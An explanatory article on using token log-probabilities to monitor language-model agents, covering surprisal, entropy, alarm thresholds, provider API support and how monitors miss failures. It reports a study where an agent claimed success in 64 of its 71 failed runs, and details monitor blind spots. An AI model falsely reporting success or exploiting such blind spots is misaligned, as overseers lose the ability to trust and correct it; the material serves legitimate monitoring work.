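# Token log-probabilities as a signal for monitoring language model agents

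## What an agent monitor reads and what a token log-probability measures

A language model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to search the web, run code or issue a refund. It reads each result before writing its next action. An agent monitor is separate software that watches the agent's work and raises an alarm when it seems to be going wrong, ideally while somebody can still step in. Most of the information a monitor can use is in the agent's text and actions. But the model also computes a probability for every token it writes (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the natural logarithm of that probability, called the log-probability or logprob, might help the monitor detect problems. Some model providers return logprobs and others withhold them, so anyone who builds a monitor has to decide how useful they are.

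Asking an agent how it did is a poor way to monitor it. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop-computer tasks. It failed 71, and 64 of those runs ended with a claim of success.

### One run, step by step

A step is one model call and the action it leads to. For example, a customer asks a shop's customer-service agent to refund the kettle she bought in March. The harness, which is the software around the model, builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the customer's message. The model writes that it needs to find the order, then writes a tool call, `list_orders`. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the model's context. The result lists order 4417 (a kettle, March), order 4471 (a kettle, May) and order 4490 (a toaster, March).

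In the second step, the model calls `refund` with order number 4471, which is the order for the wrong kettle. Because 4471 is a real order, the shop's system accepts the request and returns a confirmation. In the third step, the model writes its final claim, that it has refunded the March kettle. The whole sequence of steps is called a run.

The harness can log something at every step. It can record the prompt's text and length, and the text of the model's reasoning as far as the model's interface exposes it. Kumar and colleagues searched the reasoning text for phrases like "not working" and "going in circles", using sixteen patterns fixed in advance, and found a match in 59 of the 71 failed runs and 131 of the 290 successful ones. The failed runs were 2.4 times as long, so length explains some of that gap. The harness can also log the name and arguments of each tool call, check whether the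 agent recently made the same call, and record the result's error flag, delay and text. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a simple classifier predicts later failure from the first tool interaction alone, using features such as the word overlap between the question, the search query and the returned document. Finally, the harness can compare the agent's closing claim with the log, for example to check whether the agent made a refund call at all.

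All of these readings look normal on the refund run. Nothing returned an error, the agent never repeated itself, and it made a refund call. Only somebody who compared the order number with the dates would notice the mistake.

### Three kinds of access

| Kind of record | In the refund run | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural signals | reasoning text, tool calls and arguments, results, errors, timing, token counts | the harness or its logs |
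| Token log-probabilities | one number for each token of reasoning, tool call and final claim | an API that returns them, or a self-hosted model |
| Internal activations | the vectors inside the network as it processes each token | the model's weights, or a server modified to export the vectors |

A monitor can compute behavioural signals without access to the model's probabilities or internals. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compute 31 counts, rates and indicators directly from the log of a web agent's run. They get another 18 by querying the agent repeatedly at the same point and measuring how much its answers agree, which means paying for extra model calls.

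Log-probabilities normally cover only the tokens the model writes. Fewer services offer the access needed to score its input, which includes the prompt and tool results. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) accordingly describes a run as a chain of actions and observations in which each action has a list of its tokens' log-probabilities.

Reading activations requires the most access to the model. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector at the last token of each action, taken from one chosen layer of the network, and recovers it by running the logged text through the model again. This requires the model's weights, so an operator who rents a closed model through an API can't do it.

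Researchers disagree about whether log-probabilities count as model internals or observable behaviour. Pan and colleagues count token-level scores among the model's internals. Ruan and colleagues put the average log-probability of an action into their "surface" monitor, next to token counts and error messages, because a serving API can return it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) also includes log-probabilities in its basic telemetry, the record kept of each step. That record has 43 numbers, of which 32 encode the step's text, four summarise its token surprisals, and seven describe the action, its delay, its length and any error. A result for "behavioural" or "observable" monitoring may therefore already depend on log-probabilities, so a reader has to check the feature list before concluding whether they are needed.

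### From scores to surprisal and entropy

Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. The software then draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer context. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" as the next word.

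In the earlier example, the agent has written `refund(order_id="44` and must complete the number. Assume the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, although a real one has many thousands.

| Next token | Score | *e* to the score | Probability | Log-probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (the right order) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| 71 (the wrong kettle) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
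| 90 (the toaster) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 2.41 |

A log-probability of 0 would mean certainty, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. Surprisal is the same number with its sign reversed, so unlikely tokens score high. The logarithm is convenient because the probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The log-probability of the whole refund call is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A monitor can also average those values or find the lowest.

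Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, whichever token the draw happens to pick. It is the average surprisal, weighted by probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For the three order numbers, this gives 0.665 × 0.41 + 0.245 × 1.41 + 0.090 × 2.41, or about 0.83. With three tokens, the sum ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

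Either measure can be high when the other is low. If the model samples 17, surprisal is only 0.41, although the entropy of 0.83 shows that the choice was uncertain. If the probabilities were instead 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, entropy would be only 0.11, but about one draw in fifty would produce one of the two unlikely tokens, with a surprisal of 4.61. A monitor that used only entropy would miss this. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which applies both measures to models that control robots, also distinguishes between likelihood scores, which depend on the sampled token, and entropy, which reflects the full distribution. An API that returns only the chosen token's log-probability therefore provides enough data to compute surprisal but not entropy. One that also returns a few top alternatives (the most likely candidates at each position) allows entropy to be approximated.

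### Why an unlikely token might signal trouble

The refund run is a best case for monitoring with log-probabilities. The behavioural record shows no problem, but at the token where the run went wrong, the model assigned a probability of 0.245 to what it wrote and 0.665 to a different order number. A monitor with access to the top alternatives could have held the refund for a human to check.

The monitor would have had to check at the right moment, though. Zhang and colleagues point out that an early low-confidence decision, such as picking the wrong tool, can spoil every later step, yet leave the agent highly confident in a wrong result. Here, once 4471 and the shop's confirmation are in the context, a cheerful message about a completed refund is the natural continuation, and its tokens may all have high probability.

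### Likely wording and correct action

The value 0.245 is the probability of this wording given this context. For several reasons, it can differ from the probability that the refund is right.

Several good wordings can split the probability between them, so a token can have a high surprisal when nothing is wrong. Suppose the final message could open in four equally natural ways, each with a probability of 0.25. Whichever one the model writes has a surprisal of 1.39, almost the same as the 1.41 of the wrong order number that lost a customer her refund. The entropy is also 1.39, well above the 0.83 at the mistake. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026), which scores tool calls with a second model's log-probabilities, reduces this problem by using only the tokens of argument values, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing.

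A model may also assign high likelihood to fluent but incorrect output, which is the reason Custers and Aslansefat (2026) give in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* for not treating log-probabilities as chances of success. Zhao and colleagues add that raw likelihood favours generic argument values, which would look plausible whatever the user had asked for. If the order list had contained a wrong number, the model could have copied it with a probability near 1. Dubey concludes that no telemetry can catch a well-formed wrong value like this without an outside reference to check it against.

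Over a longer run, token log-probabilities track an agent's success even less closely. According to *TRACER* (2026), token-level confidence can stay high while an agent loops or misuses its tools. High confidence during a loop is not very surprising, since a call that already appears three times in the context is easy to predict a fourth time. *Last Step Matters* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which search agents go through a stretch of low confidence, switch to a new line of search and succeed.

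Reported log-probabilities can also depend on the sampling temperature, a number by which the software divides all the scores before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the three order numbers get probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 2 they get 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The surprisal of the wrong kettle falls from 2.14 to 1.18 with no change in the model or the task. Some servers avoid this by reporting values from before the adjustment. The current version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, does so, according to a reply in the forum thread *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*. But these servers still sample from the adjusted probabilities, so they pick unlikely tokens more often at a higher temperature, and the average unadjusted surprisal at this position would rise from 0.56 at a temperature of 0.5 to 1.09 at 2.

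Custers and Aslansefat's system of four cooperating agents for insurance modelling converts log-probabilities into an estimated probability that the whole workflow succeeds. The estimate was 87.1% with every agent at a temperature of 0.2, and 59.2% with every agent at 0.7. Both figures are confidences computed from log-probabilities, not counts of successful workflows.

The numbers also don't carry over from one model to another. In the same study, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B each completed eight of ten ordinary runs, with average workflow confidences of 0.73 and 0.60. When the researchers planted errors in the data, the Llama system detected 45% of them, despite its higher average confidence in ordinary runs, and the Qwen system detected 90%. The same problem can arise with a new version of a single model. Instruction tuning, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, continues a model's training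 on examples of instructions and suitable responses, and any further training can change the scores used to compute log-probabilities. Custers and Aslansefat propose treating the log-probability as a raw feature and using validation runs with known outcomes to fit a function that maps it to a chance of success.

### Ranking runs and setting an alarm

Whatever signals go into it, a monitor ends up giving each run a risk score. Here are six finished runs, scored by average surprisal.

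| Run | Outcome | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 0.9 |
| B | succeeded | 0.7 |
| C | failed | 0.6 |
| D | failed | 0.4 |
| E | succeeded | 0.3 |
| F | succeeded | 0.2 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a monitor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, with ties counting half. Three failures and three successes make nine pairs of one failure and one success. The monitor orders seven of them correctly but wrongly ranks run B above C and D. Its AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A classifier built on 14 uncertainty measures in *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) reaches at most 0.73 on completed runs.

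A predictor can reach a high AUROC by separating hard tasks from easy ones, even if it can't tell failed runs from successful runs of the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that an agent attempts ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one has an AUROC of 0.900 over the twenty runs, though it uses no information from the runs themselves. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.500. A log-probability score could reach a high AUROC in the same way if hard tasks lower the model's token log-probabilities on every attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

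AUROC also doesn't determine the score threshold above which the monitor should raise an alarm. Each threshold has a false-alarm rate, which is the share of successful runs that the monitor flags. With a threshold of 0.5, the toy monitor flags A, B and C, catching two of the three failures with a false-alarm rate of one in three. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags only A, so it has no false alarms but misses two failures. If a model update then adds 0.7 to every score, the order of the runs stays the same and AUROC is still 0.78, but the monitor now flags all six runs at the 0.8 threshold, and its false-alarm rate is 100%.

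Dubey found the opposite failure on real data. On 1,882 agent runs from another project's collection, his monitor ranked failures above successes with an AUROC of 0.745, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected only 4.8% of the failures. He attributes this to the alarm needing several steps to accumulate evidence, since 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong. Kumar and colleagues did much better with a purely behavioural alarm calibrated on successful runs of the same agent. It detected 42.3% of failures at a measured false-alarm rate of 6.6%.

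The difference is large for an operator with 1,000 runs a day, 50 of which fail. A monitor that catches 4.8% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about two of the failed runs and about 48 of the good ones. A monitor with the rates Kumar and colleagues measured would flag about 21 failed runs and 63 good ones.

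## Which model APIs return log-probabilities, and for which tokens

A monitor can use log-probabilities only if the model's API returns them, and the APIs for the strongest closed models often don't. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 without support for them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), and users of Google's newer Gemini models report that they can't get them either. APIs for some other models do return log-probabilities, but OpenAI's return them only for the text of the agent's messages, not for the tokens of tool calls, which the agent uses to take actions such as issuing a refund or deleting a file.

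### Support by provider

The entries for OpenAI come from its November 2026 documentation. Those for Google come from user posts on its developer forum, which are weaker evidence.

| API | Returns log-probabilities? | Parameters | Top alternatives | Current reasoning models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses | yes, for message text | `include` with `message.output_text.logprobs`; `top_logprobs` | 0 to 20 | only with reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow | documentation, November 2026 |
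| OpenAI, Chat Completions | yes, for message text | `logprobs`; `top_logprobs` | 0 to 20 | as above | documentation, November 2026 |
| OpenAI, Agents (beta) | not confirmed | – | – | not confirmed | – |
| Anthropic, OpenAI-compatible endpoint | no, it ignores the field | `logprobs` | none | not confirmed for 2026 | documentation, September 2025 |
| Anthropic, native API | not confirmed | – | – | not confirmed | – |
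| Google, `generateContent` (Gemini API and Vertex AI) | for some older models | `response_logprobs`; `logprobs` | 5 in a request that worked | missing for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash | users' reports |
| Google, Interactions | no | none | none | no | a user's report |
| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI models | not for reasoning models | `logprobs`; `top_logprobs` | not confirmed | no | documentation from the GPT-5 period |
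| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI models | not confirmed | – | – | not confirmed | – |
| xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek | not confirmed | – | – | not confirmed | – |

In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters from any request unless reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, is set to `none`. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no `none` setting, so the rule excludes them entirely. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, and the guidance implies but does not state that they return log-probabilities when reasoning is off. An operator who wants log-probabilities from a GPT-6 model therefore has to give up both the strongest model and reasoning, which may make the agent slightly easier to monitor but more likely to fail.

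The API also limits which models can call tools. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra can call them only through the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can also call functions through the older Chat Completions API, but only with reasoning off. OpenAI shut down a third interface, the Assistants API, on 26 August 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the legacy Completions endpoint as unsupported for that model. The documentation also keeps changing. The sample request in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* names GPT-6.2 Astra, a model the GPT-6 guide doesn't cover.

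Google's support has changed without much warning. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer had been getting log-probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Then the same request failed with an error that the model did not support them. Another user guessed that the models were moving from preview to production, but also reported that log-probabilities had stopped working for Gemini 2.5. The 2.5 outage was probably temporary, because J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, still got log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none on either Vertex AI or Google AI Studio.

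Google's other interfaces also have gaps. In the thread *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer reports that the newer Interactions API's configuration lacks the log-probability fields of `generateContent`. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin tried Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible endpoint, which rejected `logprobs` as an unknown field. A reply confirmed that Google did not yet support it there. Even where log-probabilities are available, request limits may be too low for monitoring. One user in *Get logprobs at output token level* hit a daily limit on requests with log-probabilities after three calls, fewer than most agents make in a single run.

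Anthropic also offers an endpoint for software written for OpenAI's library. In September 2025, Anthropic listed `logprobs` among the fields this endpoint ignores. An ignored field is easy to miss because the request still succeeds and the answer looks normal. According to Anthropic's current page, the endpoint still ignores some fields, including `strict`, which would guarantee that a tool call follows its declared format.

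A cloud host may support different features from the company that made the model. Azure's documentation from the GPT-5 period lists both log-probability parameters as unsupported for reasoning models. A sample GPT-5 reply published by Microsoft has `"logprobs": null`, but this is weak evidence because the sample request didn't ask for log-probabilities. Searching a host's reference for `logprobs` can also mislead, because the option may be for a different kind of model. Microsoft's Azure reference, for example, describes one for models that transcribe speech. Amazon Bedrock has offered OpenAI models through a Responses-style endpoint since 1 June 2026, and OpenAI warns that the supported features vary by region.

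### Messages, tool calls and hidden reasoning

An API can support log-probabilities and still return none for the tokens that specify an agent's actions. This happens when the API splits the model's output into several types of item and only one type has a field for log-probabilities, even though the model computes a probability for every token.

In the Responses API, as documented in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the text of a message can have a list with one entry per token, giving the token, its bytes, its log-probability and the top alternatives. A function call is a separate item with the function's name, the arguments as a string, some identifiers and a status, but no list of log-probabilities. The items for web searches and for clicks and keystrokes on a computer have no such list either. In Chat Completions, the description of the parameter that requests log-probabilities limits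 them to output tokens "returned in the `content` of `message`".

In the refund run, the model wrote the wrong order number in the arguments of a function call, so this removes the one useful log-probability. The API would return log-probabilities only for text such as the closing message, whose tokens may all be likely. A monitor that averaged them would rate the agent as confident.

OpenAI doesn't return log-probabilities for reasoning tokens either. The Responses API can return an encrypted copy of these tokens, which a developer can pass back to the model in a later request, but the developer can't read them or get their probabilities. This would limit the value of log-probabilities even if OpenAI returned them for the visible text of its reasoning models. If the model chooses order 4471 during its hidden reasoning, the visible text may only repeat that choice, with a probability near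 1.

With reasoning off, an operator can instruct the agent to announce each action in a message before taking it, for example "I will refund order 4471". The API then returns the log-probability and alternatives for the order number in the message, before the agent copies it into the function call. The harness has to check that the announcement and the call agree. It can distinguish announcements from closing claims by OpenAI's labels, which are `commentary` for intermediate messages and `final_answer` for final ones.

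Another way is to drop function calls and have the agent write its actions as ordinary text, which the harness reads and executes. The agents that Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) built for *AGENTSTOP*, a system that stops failing agents early to save energy, write their actions as code. The operator then has to catch badly formed actions without the API's help. Having the API enforce a format may not solve this, because doing so may also remove the log-probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities with its reply to "Hello!" but an empty list when the reply had to follow a JSON schema (a fixed structure of named fields). GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities in both cases.

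### Requests that succeed without returning the numbers

Documented support doesn't guarantee that a given combination of settings works. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, which ran until March 2026, a developer tried several combinations on four OpenAI models through the Responses API.

| Request | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| `include` only | works | works |
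| `top_logprobs` only | succeeds, returns none | succeeds, returns none |
| both, with one alternative | works | works |
| both, with two or more alternatives | works up to 5 | server error |

Another developer in the thread found that `include` alone returned the chosen token's log-probability with an empty list of alternatives, so a monitor couldn't estimate entropy. Even one alternative would help, because at the wrong order number it would show that the model had given a different number a higher probability. Later in the thread, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini still produced a server error.

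Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. A refusal, such as OpenAI's message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities, stops the request, so somebody will notice. A server error may look like an ordinary outage, and a harness that retries failed requests could repeat this one indefinitely. A successful reply with an empty log-probability list is worse, because the agent continues while the monitor has no input. This can happen intermittently, as in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, where a user reports asking a GPT-4.1 model for log-probabilities every time and getting them only some of the time.

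A monitor also needs a rule for missing values. Many programs replace a missing number with 0, but a log-probability of 0 means certainty. A step with no data would then look like the most confident step of the run, and if the API stopped returning log-probabilities, the monitor would stop raising alarms. Placeholder values can instead cause false alarms. OpenAI users have reported log-probabilities of −9999, and in a step of 200 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.3, one such value raises the average to about 50. The monitor should record "no data" as a separate state and either fall back on behavioural signals or raise a maintenance alert.

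Anyone choosing an API can check most of this with a test request. The request has to use the production model, reasoning effort, tools and output format, since any of these can stop the API from returning log-probabilities. It should also make the agent call a tool, to show whether the API returns log-probabilities for the argument tokens. Repeating the test daily would reveal if a provider stopped returning them, as happened on Vertex AI. The same test works for xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Bedrock.

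### Self-hosted models

An operator who runs the model can avoid most of these limits. On the server, the reasoning, tool call and final message are one sequence of tokens, which software later splits into separate items. Anyone with access to that sequence can get a log-probability for the order number as easily as for the final message.

For each run, Pham and colleagues recorded every token the model generated with its log-probability, along with the tool calls, their outputs and whether the agent completed the task. They took the log-probabilities from the inference engine, the program that runs the model, and named llama.cpp as one that provides them. Engines and their versions can differ in what they return, so an operator using llama.cpp, vLLM or Ollama should run a test request on the installed version to see what it returns, and also check whether the values come from before or after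 the temperature adjustment.

An operator who hosts the model can also recover log-probabilities that nobody saved, by running the logged text through the model again and reading the probability of each token. Ruan and colleagues used the same method to get their activations. The context has to match the original exactly, including the tool descriptions and any hidden formatting. With a closed model, log-probabilities that weren't saved usually can't be recovered.

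Running the model on one's own hardware restricts the choice of models. Pham and colleagues put the limit for a consumer device with 24 GB of memory at about 30 billion parameters, and reaching it requires storing the weights at lower precision and using a model that activates only part of its network for each token. When they ran a coding agent with a model of this size on a laptop, one task took about ten minutes and more than 30 model calls, the graphics processor repeatedly drew over 40 watts, and its temperature approached 95°C. A company with its own servers can run larger open models, but not GPT-6 Astra. If the agent has to use a closed model, the remaining option is to have a second model score its actions, as Zhao and colleagues do.

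### From the API's reply to the stored log

Most monitoring records don't include log-probabilities, but they can still be detailed. Kumar and colleagues recorded about 9,100 model calls. For each step, they saved the screenshot, the reasoning text, the action and four numbers: how much the screen changed, how long the step took, how many tokens the model wrote and how long its reasoning was. The harness can measure all of this itself or read it from the API's ordinary reply.

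Closed APIs still return several such fields after they stop returning log-probabilities. Chat Completions returns a separate count of reasoning tokens, so a monitor can detect that a model reasoned for an unusually long time even when it can't read the reasoning. The Responses API returns a reason when an answer is incomplete, such as reaching the token limit or triggering a content filter. With Astra, OpenAI also runs its own misalignment monitor, which can stop a conversation. The resulting error may include an explanation and a category, such as a potentially unintended data transfer or a potentially unintended destructive action. These errors are worth logging, although they don't include the measurements behind OpenAI's verdict.

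Log-probabilities can also get lost between the API and the database. Many teams store their records through a tracing library, which copies selected fields from each model call into a standard format. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has naming conventions for calls to generative models, and agent toolkits often have their own trace formats. If a format has no field for log-probabilities, or the library doesn't fill it, the trace won't include them even if the harness received them. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has a `top_logprobs` setting that requests them, but an operator still has to check a stored trace to confirm that they were saved. If they are missing, the harness can compute a summary for each step and save it as a custom field.

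The amount of storage depends mainly on how many alternatives the operator keeps. Suppose a run has 8,000 output tokens, and the log saves the chosen token and 20 alternatives at each position. Each entry takes 8 bytes, four for the token's number in the vocabulary and four for its log-probability:

$$8{,}000 \times 21 \times 8 = 1{,}344{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

This is about 1.3 MB per run. Saving the raw API reply takes much more space, because it contains each token both as text and as a list of bytes. An entry for the token " order" takes about 72 characters, and at that size the same run needs about 12 MB.

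| What the log keeps | Per run | Per day at 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The API's reply as text, 20 alternatives | 12 MB | 12 GB |
| Compact entries, 20 alternatives | 1.3 MB | 1.3 GB |
| Compact entries, chosen token only | 64 kB | 64 MB |
| Ten smallest log-probabilities per step, 11 steps | 440 bytes | 440 kB |

The last row follows the features that Pham and colleagues use. Their question-answering agents take at most ten steps, plus an eleventh if they are forced to answer, and the supervisor uses the ten least likely tokens of each step. At 4 bytes per number, that comes to 440 bytes. A summary this small limits later analysis. For example, an operator who decides after six months to look only at argument values won't know which of a step's ten numbers came from an argument.

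Most companies can afford to store even the largest of these logs, so storage is rarely a good reason to do without log-probabilities. Privacy may matter more, because the top alternatives contain text that the agent never sent to anybody. In the refund run they include the customer's other order numbers, and in another deployment they could include names or passwords from the context. The log therefore needs the same access controls as the prompts.

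### Why providers withhold them

OpenAI's changelog lists the loss of log-probabilities in Astra as a migration consideration but gives no reason for it. Its error message for reasoning models states the restriction without explaining it. J_Kvt asked Google whether the missing log-probabilities in newer Gemini models were a bug or a strategic decision, and whether support would return.

Providers may limit access to log-probabilities partly because they reveal information about the model. In 2024, researchers used the outputs of a commercial model's API to recover the size of its internal vectors and, in some cases, its final layer. At each position, a model multiplies an internal vector by a fixed matrix, the final layer, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the vector has 4,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Across any number of prompts, the lists of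 100,000 scores can vary in only 4,000 independent directions. An outsider with enough lists can count these directions to learn the vector's size, and can use them to recover the matrix up to a change of coordinates. If an API returns only 20 alternatives per position, an attacker needs many queries to rebuild each list, and the provider can make this harder by restricting the API settings that help attackers do it.

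Log-probabilities are also useful for training a copy of a model, because they show how likely the original model was to produce alternative tokens as well as the one it sampled. A company that spends heavily on training has an interest in keeping them from competitors.

It is unclear how much these concerns explain the recent withdrawals. In the same release, OpenAI also removed custom values for temperature and `top_p` (another sampling setting) from Astra, and neither setting returns probabilities. That would fit a simpler explanation, that OpenAI standardized how its reasoning models sample and stopped supporting the related options. The reason matters to anyone planning a monitor, because a provider is more likely to restore a feature it dropped for convenience than one it considers a security risk.

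## Turning token log-probabilities into a score for a step or a run

An operator has to turn thousands of token log-probabilities into a score that a monitor can compare with a threshold. The operator must decide which tokens to count, how to summarise them within a step and how to combine the steps. These choices can greatly affect how clearly a mistake shows up in the score.

### Which tokens to count

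Besides any reasoning, a step contains a tool name, argument values, and the brackets, quotation marks and equals signs of the call format. The format tokens usually have a probability near 1 whether or not the call is right, so including them raises the step's average even when other tokens have low probabilities.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) proposes counting only tokens where the model has to choose between a probably correct continuation and a probably wrong one. This keeps the tokens that determine which function the model calls. It drops equals signs and fragments such as `cul`, `pt` and `ure`, which only complete a function name the model has already begun. A hand-written program for this selection kept 54% of a Ministral model's output. Another version kept 57% and selected nearly the same tokens.

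In one example from the same paper, the model adds the argument `year=1882` to a call that should have no year. The uncertain token is the argument's name, `year`, so a monitor that scored only argument values, as Zhao and colleagues do, could miss it. Such a monitor could also miss uncertainty at a closing bracket where the model should have added another argument.

A monitor can also weight tokens instead of keeping or dropping them. TokenSAR, described in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), weights each token by how much the meaning of the text changes without it. To find the weights, the monitor has to compare the full text with a copy missing one token, and repeat this for every token, which takes a lot of compute for a long step.

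Reasoning tokens may contain the only sign of doubt about an action, but most of the unlikely tokens in a long stretch of reasoning reflect only a choice of wording. It is probably best to score the reasoning, tool name and arguments separately, then test which scores help.

### Summarising one step

Let a step have $n$ tokens with log-probabilities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$. The two simplest statistics are the mean and the minimum:

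$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i \qquad\qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i \ell_i$$

A compromise is to sort the log-probabilities from lowest to highest, written $\ell_{(1)} \le \ell_{(2)} \le \dots$, and keep the first $k$. A monitor can pass these to a classifier as separate numbers or average them:

$$\text{mean of the } k \text{ smallest} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell_{(j)}$$

Suppose a tool call has 40 tokens. One is a wrong argument value with a probability of 0.35, and the other 39 each have a probability of 0.99. The log-probability is about −1.05 for the wrong token and −0.010 for each of the others. Now suppose the same call follows 360 tokens of reasoning, also at 0.99 each, so the whole step has 400 tokens.

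| Statistic | 40 tokens, no mistake | 40 tokens, one mistake | 400 tokens, no mistake | 400 tokens, one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.40 | −1.44 | −4.02 | −5.06 |
| Mean | −0.010 | −0.036 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Minimum | −0.010 | −1.05 | −0.010 | −1.05 |
| Mean of ten smallest | −0.010 | −0.114 | −0.010 | −0.114 |

The sum is a poor risk score because the long step without a mistake looks worse than the short step with one. The mean removes this problem but dilutes the mistake. A mistake in the long step lowers the mean only from −0.010 to −0.013, and a step with no mistake would have an even lower mean if each of its tokens had a probability of 0.987.

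*Language Model Cascades* (2024) describes the same trade-off in systems that pass a question from a small model to a larger one when the small model has low confidence in its answer. Summing the log-probabilities favours short answers even when they are worse. Averaging them can over-correct, so the system sends questions with short answers to the larger model too often. Either method can hide a single very uncertain token.

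Entropy uses the alternatives as well as the chosen token. Since an API returns only the top $K$ tokens at each position, the monitor first rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j} \qquad\qquad H_K = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde p_k \ln \tilde p_k$$

If $K$ is too small, this underestimates the entropy. For the three order numbers in the refund run, using only the top two would give 0.58 instead of 0.83. Twenty alternatives are usually enough. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026), a paper on a detector of false or unsupported answers, reports that the top 20 tokens had 95% to 99.7% of the probability across 12 models, compared with 88% to 98% for the top five.

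Lower entropy can be a worse sign. Suppose an agent samples a wrong argument value that had a probability of 0.35. If one other value has the remaining 0.65, the entropy is 0.65 nats. If 13 other values share it equally, the entropy is 2.31 nats. For an order number, the first case is more worrying, because the model gave a different order nearly twice the probability. A monitor should therefore also record whether the chosen token was the most probable one.

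### How length can pass for uncertainty

The minimum looks best in the table above because every ordinary token has a probability of 0.99. In real text, a successful step also contains some unlikely tokens, and a longer step has more chances to produce one. If each healthy token has a probability $q$ of falling below the monitor's cut-off, and tokens are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tokens does so is

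$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1%, this is 33% for a step of 40 tokens and 98% for a step of 400. Almost every long step would trigger the monitor, even when nothing was wrong. Unlikely tokens tend to cluster, so the true figures may be lower, but longer steps would still trigger it more often.

Including fewer tokens in the score reduces both dilution and false alarms. Here is the 400-token step again, assuming eight of its tokens are argument values.

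| Tokens counted | Number | Mean with the mistake | Chance that a healthy step falls below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole step | 400 | −0.013 | 98% |
| Tool call | 40 | −0.036 | 33% |
| Argument values | 8 | −0.140 | 8% |

Keeping the $k$ smallest values doesn't remove the length effect. On average, 0.4 tokens fall below the cut-off in a healthy 40-token step and four in a healthy 400-token step, so several of the longer step's ten smallest values would look suspicious.

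Failed runs are often longer, as they were in Kumar and colleagues' desktop tests, so a score based on the minimum could predict failure simply by tracking length. A monitor can get the length from the token count without log-probabilities.

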